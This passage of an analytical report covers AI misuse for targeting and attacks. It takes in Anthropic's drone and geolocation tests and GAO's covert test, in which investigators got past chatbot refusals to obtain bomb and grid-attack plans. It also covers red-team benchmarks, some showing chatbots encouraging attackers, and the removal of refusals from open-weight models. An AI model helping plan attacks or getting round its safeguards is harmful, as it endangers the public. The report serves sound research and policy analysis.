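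Hit rates fell sharply as the task got harder. Against a brightly coloured parked car, Opus 5 hit on 80% of its launches and Kimi K3 on 15%. When the car was moving at road speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 47% and Kimi K3's to about one hit in 60 launches. No model hit consistently when the car was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. The overall 20% hit rate therefore depends on how many hard settings the researchers included. It also counts the early launches, when the model was still correcting its mistakes, so its finished software probably had a higher hit rate.

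Each setting had only five separate trials of 12 launches, and launches within a trial shared much of the same software, so a gap such as the one between the two Mythos models (70% and 53% against the parked car) could easily be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

Dropping an object near a target was easier. When the target stood still, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every drop within five metres, and Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights. With a slowly moving target, Mythos Preview succeeded on 77% and Kimi K3 on 53%. In strong, gusting wind, Opus 5 still succeeded on 28%, while Kimi K3 almost never succeeded.

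The last test measured navigation. Kimi K3 usually reached its destination when satellite positioning worked, but ended more than 100 metres away whenever there was interference. Opus 5 finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when the signal dropped out. No model navigated successfully under the hardest interference.

Anthropic describes these scores as a floor, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner to notice errors. That is reasonable for the software, but part failures and scenes more varied than the simple simulated ones can lower a real drone's performance. Anthropic accepts that only hardware tests could show whether the software would work reliably in battle, and that materials and manufacturing will continue to limit what groups can build. Its concern is based on both the simulations and cases in which it caught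 people using Claude for weapons work.

The most important missing result is how well human engineers do the same tasks, with and without a model. The researchers also did not compare the models' software with software that people can already buy or download.

### Whether the cost of analysts has protected people

Anthropic argues that the targeting results should be taken seriously because the cost of human analysis has protected people more than secrecy has. If models can do that analysis, small groups gain an ability they never had, and large services can use data they previously lacked the staff to examine.

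The reading times mentioned earlier, 11 minutes for Mythos Preview and about two and a half hours for a person, partly support the argument. The model may save less time than that on a single case, because an experienced analyst would search for names and places and skip most of the 37,000 words. Over a thousand cases, it would save a very large amount of time, since an agency can run many copies of a model at once.

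Real accounts provide stronger evidence. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. The researchers conclude that models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing cost, not necessarily by exceeding human skill. Anthropic makes a similar argument, though one of the researchers works for Anthropic. They also note that people who link their accounts openly are easier to identify than most.

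The argument fails when the information isn't there to find. In the Twitter test, none of the six models reliably came within a kilometre of home for 92% of the users. A week of posts may not have revealed where those people lived, and no amount of cheap labour would change that. They were protected more by the lack of information than by the cost of searching for it, and that protection would weaken as they posted more. When Lermen and colleagues matched users between film forums on Reddit, they found 3.1% of those who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct.

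In the Hacker News experiment, one in ten of the agent's identifications was wrong, and anyone who cared about the errors would need an analyst to find them. A security service willing to arrest a few of the wrong people would save that expense, so this kind of identification is most useful to those who care least about accuracy.

I expect the time saved to matter more to an organisation looking for thousands of people than to someone looking for one person, who could spend a week on the search.

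The account-linking test assumed that the investigator already had people's WhatsApp messages. A security service can take those from seized phones, but a small militia would rarely have them in bulk. The measurements therefore support the worry about large security services better than the worry about small groups. Photographs are an exception, because many are public and a small group could use a model straight away to work out where they were taken.

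### How far open-weight models are behind

The gap between closed and open-weight models depends heavily on the task. The table compares Kimi K3 with the best closed model in each of Anthropic's tests that produced comparable figures.

| Task and measure | Best closed model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, median error | 37.0 km (Mythos Preview) | 385 km |
| Photograph, guesses within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 16.7% |
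| Week of posts, median error | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km |
| Drone strike, all settings | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |
| Drone strike, bright parked car | 80% (Opus 5) | 15% |
| Drop within 5 m, still target | nearly 100% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5) | 83% |
| Drop within 5 m, slowly moving target | 77% (Mythos Preview) | 53% |

The two photograph rows describe the same guesses, yet Kimi K3 looks ten times worse on one and less than one and a half times worse on the other. It often could not identify the right region, which raises its median error, but it could frequently use good clues when a picture contained them. The smaller gap is the relevant one for somebody who wants an exact location.

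Kimi K3 came closest to the closed models on tasks that relied on reading and general knowledge, and was furthest behind when it had to write software for a difficult flight. The tasks with small gaps also require no drone, explosives or workshop. Open-weight models thus already offer much of what closed models do for finding people, but considerably less for guiding weapons.

Anthropic did not estimate how many months these gaps represent. On cyberattack skills, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models, and a joint British and American government assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest leading models. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If targeting and drone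 software follow a similar pattern, open-weight models should match closed models' September 2026 results by about the spring of 2027. This estimate is less certain for drone software, where Kimi K3 had much more catching up to do.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments respond to this, because it sells closed models and Kimi K3 is a direct competitor. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text models while costing 40% less. A study that draws attention to the dangers of open-weight models could help the company.

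The results are not especially flattering to Anthropic, however, because its models were the most capable in every test. All but one of the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so misuse did not depend on the company's strongest models. Other researchers can repeat the photograph and Twitter tests because both collections are public.

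There is more reason to be sceptical of the policy advice. Anthropic wants democracies to protect their advantage in advanced chips, which in practice means export controls. These controls cannot take Kimi K3 away from people who have downloaded it, and the study did not examine whether a shortage of chips explains why Chinese models were behind. Anthropic makes a better argument about a model that the Chinese state might train in secret for its army and security service. Training it would take a great many chips, and outsiders would not get to test the result.

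## Tests of whether chatbots help plan an attack

Vals AI and Anthropic tested separate parts of a targeter's job, such as marking a vehicle or working out where a photograph was taken. In 2026, three other organisations published tests of whether chatbots would help an ordinary user prepare an attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to extract complete plans using any common method that worked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenage boys in tests it ran with the broadcaster CNN. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, put a fixed set of questions to 27 models.

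The chatbots often helped in all three tests. It is harder to tell how much their help would benefit an attacker, because much of the information was already public.

### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as would-be attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots produced feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had requested the study. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the test during it.

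GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four most-used platforms, two to each scenario. GAO calls them Platforms A to D in its results, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan.

All four plans suggested a method of attack and specific sites in a major American city. The two bomb plans also gave an exact date and time, and one of the grid plans suggested a season. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that both bomb plans included advice on avoiding police attention.

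The chatbots did much of the finding and fixing in the kill chain, and part of the work of choosing what to attack and how. They could do this from text and maps alone because buildings and substations, unlike a convoy, do not move. This kind of help is therefore more useful against fixed civilian sites than against an army in the field.

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but the investigators got around them with what they describe as common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators may well have been better at this than a typical first-time user.

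One company's account of the test shows that a refusal rate can reveal little about whether a chatbot will help a persistent user. FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with the company, whose representatives said that about a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. These figures don't account for the harmful answers that GAO collected. Either the fractions are very rough, or the company counted as benign some answers that later became part of a plan. The second explanation is plausible because a question about the date of an event or the location of a building is harmless by itself. In either case, the investigators got what they wanted even though the chatbot refused or redirected about two-thirds of their requests.

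### What GAO meant by a viable plan

GAO could not test the plans by building a bomb, so it called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*. The investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

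The investigators did not check every step, but they found mistakes. One map had roads in the wrong places. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker could find such errors by visiting the site, as the investigators did. That would take time and somebody might notice the visitor, but it is not much of an obstacle.

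A more serious gap is that the experts judged instructions, while GAO's definition concerns what a person could do with them. A bomb squad commander can say whether a correctly built device would go off, but GAO had no safe way to find out whether a frightened amateur would build it correctly. "Viable" is best read as meaning that experts saw no error in the plans that would prevent an attack.

GAO ran one scenario on each platform, once. Walsh has said that this isn't a statistically significant sample, and the results cannot be used to rank the four chatbots. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. But all four attempts produced a plan. If every platform had the same chance of producing one, and that chance were below about 47%, this would happen less than one time in twenty. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that the guardrails of spring 2026 would usually have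 stopped a determined person as skilled as GAO's investigators.

### How the companies answered GAO

OpenAI said the tests were done months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, and Google also said GAO had used earlier models. All four companies told GAO they had since improved their safeguards. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

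The point about older models is fair, because chatbots change quickly and a test in spring cannot show what they would do in November. Vals AI later found that newer models still marked targets in images when the request was given a fictional purpose. But developers have worked much harder to prevent chatbots from helping with explosives than from marking targets in images, so GAO's methods might no longer work, and only repeating the test could show whether they do.

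GAO and Anthropic disagree less than the exchange suggests, since neither claims that the guardrails are impossible to bypass. According to Lichtenberg, GAO cited a June statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to bypasses. The company told GAO that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and adds layers to improve the odds. The important question is how much time and skill a bypass takes, and less than 12 hours with common techniques is not much for someone planning a mass killing.

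GAO made no recommendations. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

### Ten chatbots and the 13-year-old accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its test, *Killer Apps*, in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys when they created accounts. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious targets and assassinations of prominent people.

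The researchers included hints of a motive in their prompts, such as racist remarks, anti-Semitic ideas, or the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The test depended partly on whether a chatbot would connect a practical question with the hostility around it. Vals AI's drone survey posed a similar problem.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses, often adding details of a crisis helpline. DeepSeek told a would-be attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to the Center's summary, as quoted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

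OpenAI objected to the Center's method, which is open to dispute. Some practical questions are alarming only because of what the user said earlier. Answering one raises a chatbot's rate in the Center's test, even though the answer may contain nothing that a map or a shop's website would not. Meta AI's 97% therefore measures how often it went along with the user, not how often it supplied a workable plan. GAO's result measures something different, so the two are not directly comparable. Perplexity's 100% needs even more careful interpretation, because the service is designed to search the web and summarise what it finds.

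But this objection does not explain the differences between chatbots. Claude faced the same kind of test as Perplexity and mostly refused, so developers can apparently train a chatbot to detect such hints. To tell whether Claude detected them or simply refuses too readily, researchers would also have to measure how often it refuses harmless questions from ordinary teenagers.

The age of the supposed users makes caution easier to defend. A chemist, novelist or police trainer may have a good reason to ask about violence, and a refusal hinders them. A 13-year-old who has just expressed hatred of a group and then asks a practical question about reaching its members very rarely has such a reason. Some boys who say hateful things to a chatbot are only trying to shock, and they would be refused unnecessarily and given a helpline number, but that seems a minor harm.

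Claude refused more often than almost any other chatbot in this test, yet GAO obtained an attack plan from it a few months later. These results are compatible because a model can refuse most plain requests from an apparent child and still comply when an adult spends hours rewording them. The first test is more relevant to parents, while the second is more relevant to anyone worried about a patient terrorist.

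### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism ran the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It had listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test consisted of one text question and one answer. The testers made no attempt to bypass safeguards and did not try again after a refusal.

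The testers put each request to the models in three versions, in which the user openly intended harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The models fully refused 57% of requests. About a third of all answers, or roughly three-quarters of those that were not full refusals, gave an attacker real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was identical. Both figures probably exclude answers that gave a warning and then complied. The overall refusal rate was 57%, so if the figures included those answers, and the testers used the harmful, research and no-purpose versions equally often, models would have complied with about 70% of the requests that gave no purpose. It would be strange for models to comply so much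 more often when the user gave no purpose than when the user claimed to be doing research.

Some increase is reasonable, since a person who studies terrorism should get more answers than a person who has just announced a murder. But a real attacker has no reason to reveal their plans. The 17% therefore describes only the most careless users, and the 42% is a better guide to what someone would get by telling a simple lie.

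In another 15% of answers, the model warned the user that the request was dangerous and then fulfilled it. The model had already recognised these requests as harmful, so better recognition would not have prevented the answers. A program that looked only for the language of refusal would have wrongly counted them as refusals and put the refusal rate at 72%. Kimi K3.1 Pro behaved similarly in Vals AI's drone survey.

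Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security (keeping an operation hidden), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism attributes the difference to developers building guardrails around the questions they expected. That is probably right, and it agrees with Vals AI's view that conventional weapons have received too little attention. But journalists, dissidents and people hiding from violent partners also need good advice on operational security, and many of them would be worse off if a model refused 80% of those questions.

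### How far the benchmark's figures can be trusted

Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as a lower bound, because a real user can rephrase a question. If each new wording had the same independent 57% chance of refusal, only 19% of requests would still fail after three attempts. But a model that has refused once is more likely than average to refuse again, so the true figure would be between 19% and 57%. GAO's experience suggests that persistence helps considerably.

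The averages also depend on which models were tested. Each of the 27 models counts equally, from small ones with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the developers' largest. Most are open-weight, but far more people use the few closed models, so the averages don't reflect what a typical chatbot user would encounter. Two of the 27 were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages include them, excluding them would lower the share of requests that the models did not fully refuse from 43% to about 39%.

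Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored as the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. With about 90 answers per model, each rate typically has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance. The differences between subjects are more reliable because they are based on many more answers. The effect of the stated purpose is also more reliable, because the testers varied the purpose while keeping the request the same.

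Open weights alone did not make a model comply more if its refusal training was intact. Falcon3, an open-weight model, did better than well-known closed models.

### Whether the information was already on the internet

People who doubt the importance of these tests often argue that anyone motivated enough could have found the same public information with a search engine, so refusals obstruct honest users without stopping attackers. If that is true, compliance rates are a better measure of how embarrassing the results are for developers than of how dangerous they are.

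GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but argues that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The figure of hours comes from GAO's test, but the weeks or months can only be an estimate, because GAO prompted chatbots and checked their answers without having a comparison group do the same work by search alone.

Even so, a chatbot could plausibly save an attacker a lot of time. Someone starting from nothing has to find sources, work out which of them are wrong, and fit the pieces together for a particular place and date. A chatbot can do all of this tolerably well in an afternoon, and can produce a poor version in seconds. The time matters because longer research gives an attacker more chances to lose interest, make a mistake that others notice, or confide in someone who calls the police. But the attacker also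 has to get hold of materials, assemble them and travel, and a chatbot shortens those steps much less.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure directly what chatbots add to public information. For each prompt, it had an automated agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could retrieve in a comparable time, then graded the model's answer against those results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. Nine gave answers that were accurate and practical enough to act on.

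This is better evidence than GAO's estimate because the testers compared each answer with what a searcher could find in a comparable time. Failing a model for one bad answer is a demanding standard, but one answer containing instructions of this kind may be enough to do harm. The main weakness is the searcher's time limit. An answer can exceed the threshold even if a patient person would have found the same material by the end of the month, so the result partly restates GAO's point about speed. The test also compares only texts, and it would take an experiment with two groups of people to show whether the better text leads to a better plan.

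Another reply to the objection is that uplift need not come from a single decisive paragraph. A chatbot can also correct a user's misunderstandings, suggest improvements and talk for weeks as though the project were reasonable. Tech Against Terrorism thinks these small pushes add up, particularly for a person who is becoming radicalised alone. DeepSeek's cheerful send-off is an extreme example. This argument seems sound, but conversation can also discourage an attack. Claude tried to dissuade the user in three out of four responses in the Center's test, which a search engine rarely does. A well-trained chatbot could therefore be safer than a search engine for some of these users.

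### The sceptics and the record of real attacks

The terrorism researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin concluded in the journal *CTC Sentinel* in 2026 that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they do. They used affordance theory, which asks what a technology makes possible for a particular kind of user. They also argued that many of the predicted threats are based on worst-case reasoning, with little evidence of actual use. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

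Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its guardrails and run on a private computer fits the description of a tool that terrorists like. An ordinary chatbot also fits most of that description, since it costs little or nothing, works on a phone and requires no training. Its drawback for an attacker is that the company can read the conversation.

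Some attackers have also used chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

The count does not show that AI caused those deaths. Some of the attackers would have killed people without a chatbot, perhaps in almost the same way. A person who uses ChatGPT for homework and shopping may also use it to plan a shooting, and investigators will find the conversation whether or not it made a difference. As more people adopt chatbots, the number of such cases would rise even if the models made attackers no more capable. The count also misses cases that never reached the authorities, and arrests reflect conduct from months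 or years earlier.

The sceptics are probably right about established organisations, whose experienced members could do the research themselves. Efficiency may matter more to a person acting alone, whose plan would otherwise fail for lack of skill or patience. GAO similarly warns that generative AI helps less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. Neither the tests nor the count of incidents can show how many such people there are.

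### Tumbler Ridge

One of the attacks in Canada was a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect for ChatGPT use they linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police, and months later the suspect allegedly carried out the killings, according to the Center's summary on beSpacific.

The case differs from the three tests because the guardrail that mattered was monitoring, and it worked, since staff noticed the user and closed the account. A stronger classifier or stricter refusal training would not have changed what the company knew. But a ban only removes one account with one chatbot. The user can open another, switch to a competitor or go ahead without any chatbot. Unlike the police, the company has no power to visit a home or ask about weapons.

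OpenAI's decision looks terrible in hindsight, but reporting every alarming user would also cause problems. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If its monitoring caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a thousand would be genuine. No police force could investigate every flag properly, and armed officers would turn up at some innocent people's homes because of a short story or something written on a bad night.

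Human review is meant to reduce that number, and staff already knew about the Tumbler Ridge user. Not calling the police is therefore harder to defend than it would have been after an automatic flag alone. A company can still reasonably require more evidence to call the police than to close an account, because a mistaken ban does much less damage. Whether the evidence was strong enough here depends on what the user had written. Even if it was, the police might not have been able to prevent the shooting, depending on what they could lawfully have done with the information.

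Reporting could also discourage people from confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, and they would then miss any advice it might have given to call a helpline. This is a drawback of the proposed legal duties to report users, though a limited one if the duty covers only specific and credible threats. None of these choices would have existed if the user had been running an open-weight model at home.

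## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also remove its refusals or download a copy with them already removed. This greatly expands what a user can get on explosives and similar subjects, where ordinary models refuse most requests. It matters less for much targeting work, which ordinary models rarely refuse.

### Why removal leaves the knowledge in place

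A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training, a later and shorter stage, teaches it to recognise and decline certain requests but does not erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone who can alter the weights can therefore weaken the model's refusals while keeping nearly all of its knowledge.

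People can even remove a model's refusals by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that further training on harmless material can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. A firm that trains a model on its own paperwork might weaken the refusals without noticing.

### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested versions of Meta and Google models with their guardrails removed. The Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its story, which the Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered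 version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

Google replied that such removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. The problem is indeed not limited to Google. But an evaluation of the intact model is weak evidence of how the altered one will behave, and Google did not say which it had evaluated. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses what its models can do before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. That check is more relevant, because a model keeps its abilities after its refusals are removed.

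The test shows that refusals are easy to remove, but it does not show that the models' answers are useful. The lethal dose of a well-known poison is in reference books, and the newspaper's story does not compare the answers with search engine results.

The two models with their refusals removed in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which is further evidence that such models usually comply. Their users would not have needed to persist as GAO's investigators did.

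Stripped models have also become much more common. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people produced about 89 new ones a month until November 2025, when software that automates the work appeared, and about 338 a month after that.

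10a Labs also found 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals, many of them in accounts other than the original uploader's, so deleting an original does not remove the model from circulation. One account responsible for 936 of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that many stripped models were still on the site in November.

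The maker of one program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models altered with it 13 million times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and one person can download a model many times, but it suggests that models without refusals are a small part of how people use open weights.

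It is harder to find out what people use models with their refusals removed for. 10a Labs identified 1,643 published applications that used or recommended these models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve either good or bad purposes, and general chatbots were the most common type. Someone planning an attack has little reason to publish an application, so these figures are not a good guide to what the most dangerous users do.

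### Measuring the safety gap

A model that complies with all dangerous requests poses little risk if it cannot answer them accurately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, therefore estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. It measures accuracy using harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous ones, and compliance using openly dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference between the model's score with its safeguards removed and its score with them intact.

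The following figures are invented, but they show how the measure works.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, intact | 60% | 5% | 3 |
| Smaller model, stripped | 60% | 95% | 57 |
| Larger model, intact | 80% | 5% | 4 |
| Larger model, stripped | 80% | 95% | 76 |

The gap is 54 points for the smaller model and 72 for the larger one, although both refuse equally well when intact. Anyone who tested only the intact versions would see scores of 3 and 4 and might conclude that the larger model was hardly more dangerous.

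Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, and stripping barely changed it. Most intact Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while stripped ones complied with up to 95%. The gap widened with size in both families.

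Guessing inflates this measure. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right, and with 95% compliance it would score 24. A simple correction for guessing reduces 60% accuracy to 47%, which lowers the smaller model's stripped score in the table from 57 to 44. The finding about size still holds, because the accuracies of the smallest and largest Llama models become 40% and 80%, which makes the difference between them look greater than before.

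Choosing the right answer from four options is also much easier than writing a plan that works. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to measure accuracy.

The study covered biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The gap between intact models and those with their refusals removed would probably be narrower for marking targets in images, because intact models often comply with such requests. If a model with 60% accuracy complied with 70% of requests, it would score 42, and removing its refusals would add only 15 points. Someone who wants help with targeting may therefore gain more from running a model where nobody can monitor it than from removing its refusals, and any open-weight model can be run that way unaltered.

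### What removal does to a model's behaviour

Removing a model's refusals can damage the model. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model rate answers to harmless trivia questions before and after the refusals were removed. One removal method typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method made almost no difference, so developers cannot count on damage to deter people from removing refusals.

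Such ratings may miss subtler changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared intact and stripped versions of two models, one from Google and one from Alibaba. The models made 21,600 predictions about whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. Neither intact model refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of removing the refusals.

The versions with refusals removed predicted a market rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both used fewer words expressing uncertainty. But stated confidence fell slightly in Google's model and rose in Alibaba's. None of the versions was any good at predicting the market.

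The stripped models' loss of cautious wording is more relevant to targeting than their optimism about shares, because an analyst might use such wording to decide which of a model's guesses to check. Their optimism doesn't show whether a stripped model would detect more soldiers in a photograph. However, Fafuła chose the list of uncertain words only after collecting the predictions, and both stripped models came from the same producer. If the effect carries over to targeting, most of the harm will probably fall on people the model misidentifies, since an attacker who cares little about mistakes can ignore them.

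Downloading a stripped model also means trusting whoever altered it. One of Fafuła's models came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, and he had to discard the results and start again. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone in a long chain of modifications can insert hidden behaviour. A careful armed group would have to worry about this, although an intelligence service could remove the refusals itself.

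### Computing power and hosted copies

The largest models are too big for ordinary computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Altering a model can be harder than running it. With eight such chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their standard software to remove refusals from the largest Llama, which is about a seventh of Kimi K3's size. They worked on a compressed version instead and could apply only one of their two methods.

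The hardware requirement is an obstacle to people with little money, but not a permanent one. By July 2026, researchers had reported experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3. Armies and intelligence services have their own data centres, so the hardware requirement hardly restricts them.

Most people who download a model with its refusals removed get one much smaller than Kimi K3. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the entries had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models at locating people from their writing, but that result is weak evidence of what a model several hundred times smaller could do.

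Large models are hard to run without powerful hardware, but this barrier to misuse mostly disappears once someone hosts a stripped model for others. Users then need only an account and an internet connection. Companies already sell this kind of access. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a start-up launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, the same month that the Chinese company Z.ai published the original. The start-up was targeting developers who were frustrated by the caution of mainstream models and wanted help with work such as testing computer systems by attacking them.

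The price is unlikely to deter anyone. 10a Labs found another service that charged 20 cents per million input tokens (fragments of words) for one of its stripped models. At that rate, having the model read one of the 37,000-word cases in Anthropic's account-linking test would cost about one cent, though the model might not do the task well.

But a hosted model also has an operator, who can read requests, close accounts and answer questions from the police. The operator can also restore some guardrails. According to 商傳媒, the start-up's model still does not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A hosted model with its refusals removed therefore resembles a closed model with a permissive owner, and is a poor choice for an attacker who worries about being watched. The danger is much greater if the operator keeps no records and works from a country whose authorities do not care.

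### Why licences bind weakly

Meta's terms for Llama banned military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had nevertheless adapted Llama 2 into a model for military questions. In their paper, published that June, they proposed using it for intelligence analysis and later for planning and command decisions. The paper did not show that the army had put the model into service.

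Meta said that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised. It also said that one outdated American model was unimportant when China was investing so heavily in its own. That was a reasonable point about the military balance, but it did not make the ban any more effective. Meta could not withdraw files that the researchers already had, and no court that would hear its complaint could realistically make the Chinese army comply. The public knew about the case only because the researchers had published their work, which an intelligence service trying to keep its use of Llama secret would not have done.

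A licence does deter people who have something to lose by breaking it. An American defence contractor would not want to be sued by Meta or have its customers learn that it had broken the terms. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The ban had therefore held back companies that Meta was willing to supply, but had not stopped researchers from the Chinese army from using the model.

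*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that on Hugging Face, licences with acceptable-use rules were largely replacing those without them, measured by share of downloads. These rules give a hosting company grounds to remove a model or refuse a customer, but they do not stop a user who already has the files and does not expect to be caught.

### Attempts to make safeguards survive alteration

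Researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards are harder to remove. Many papers report defences that withstood retraining on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model worse at everything else.

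It is also hard to tell which defence is best, because researchers test their own work in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis in evaluation, offers a common set of tests, and uses them to compare 21 models under nine kinds of attack.

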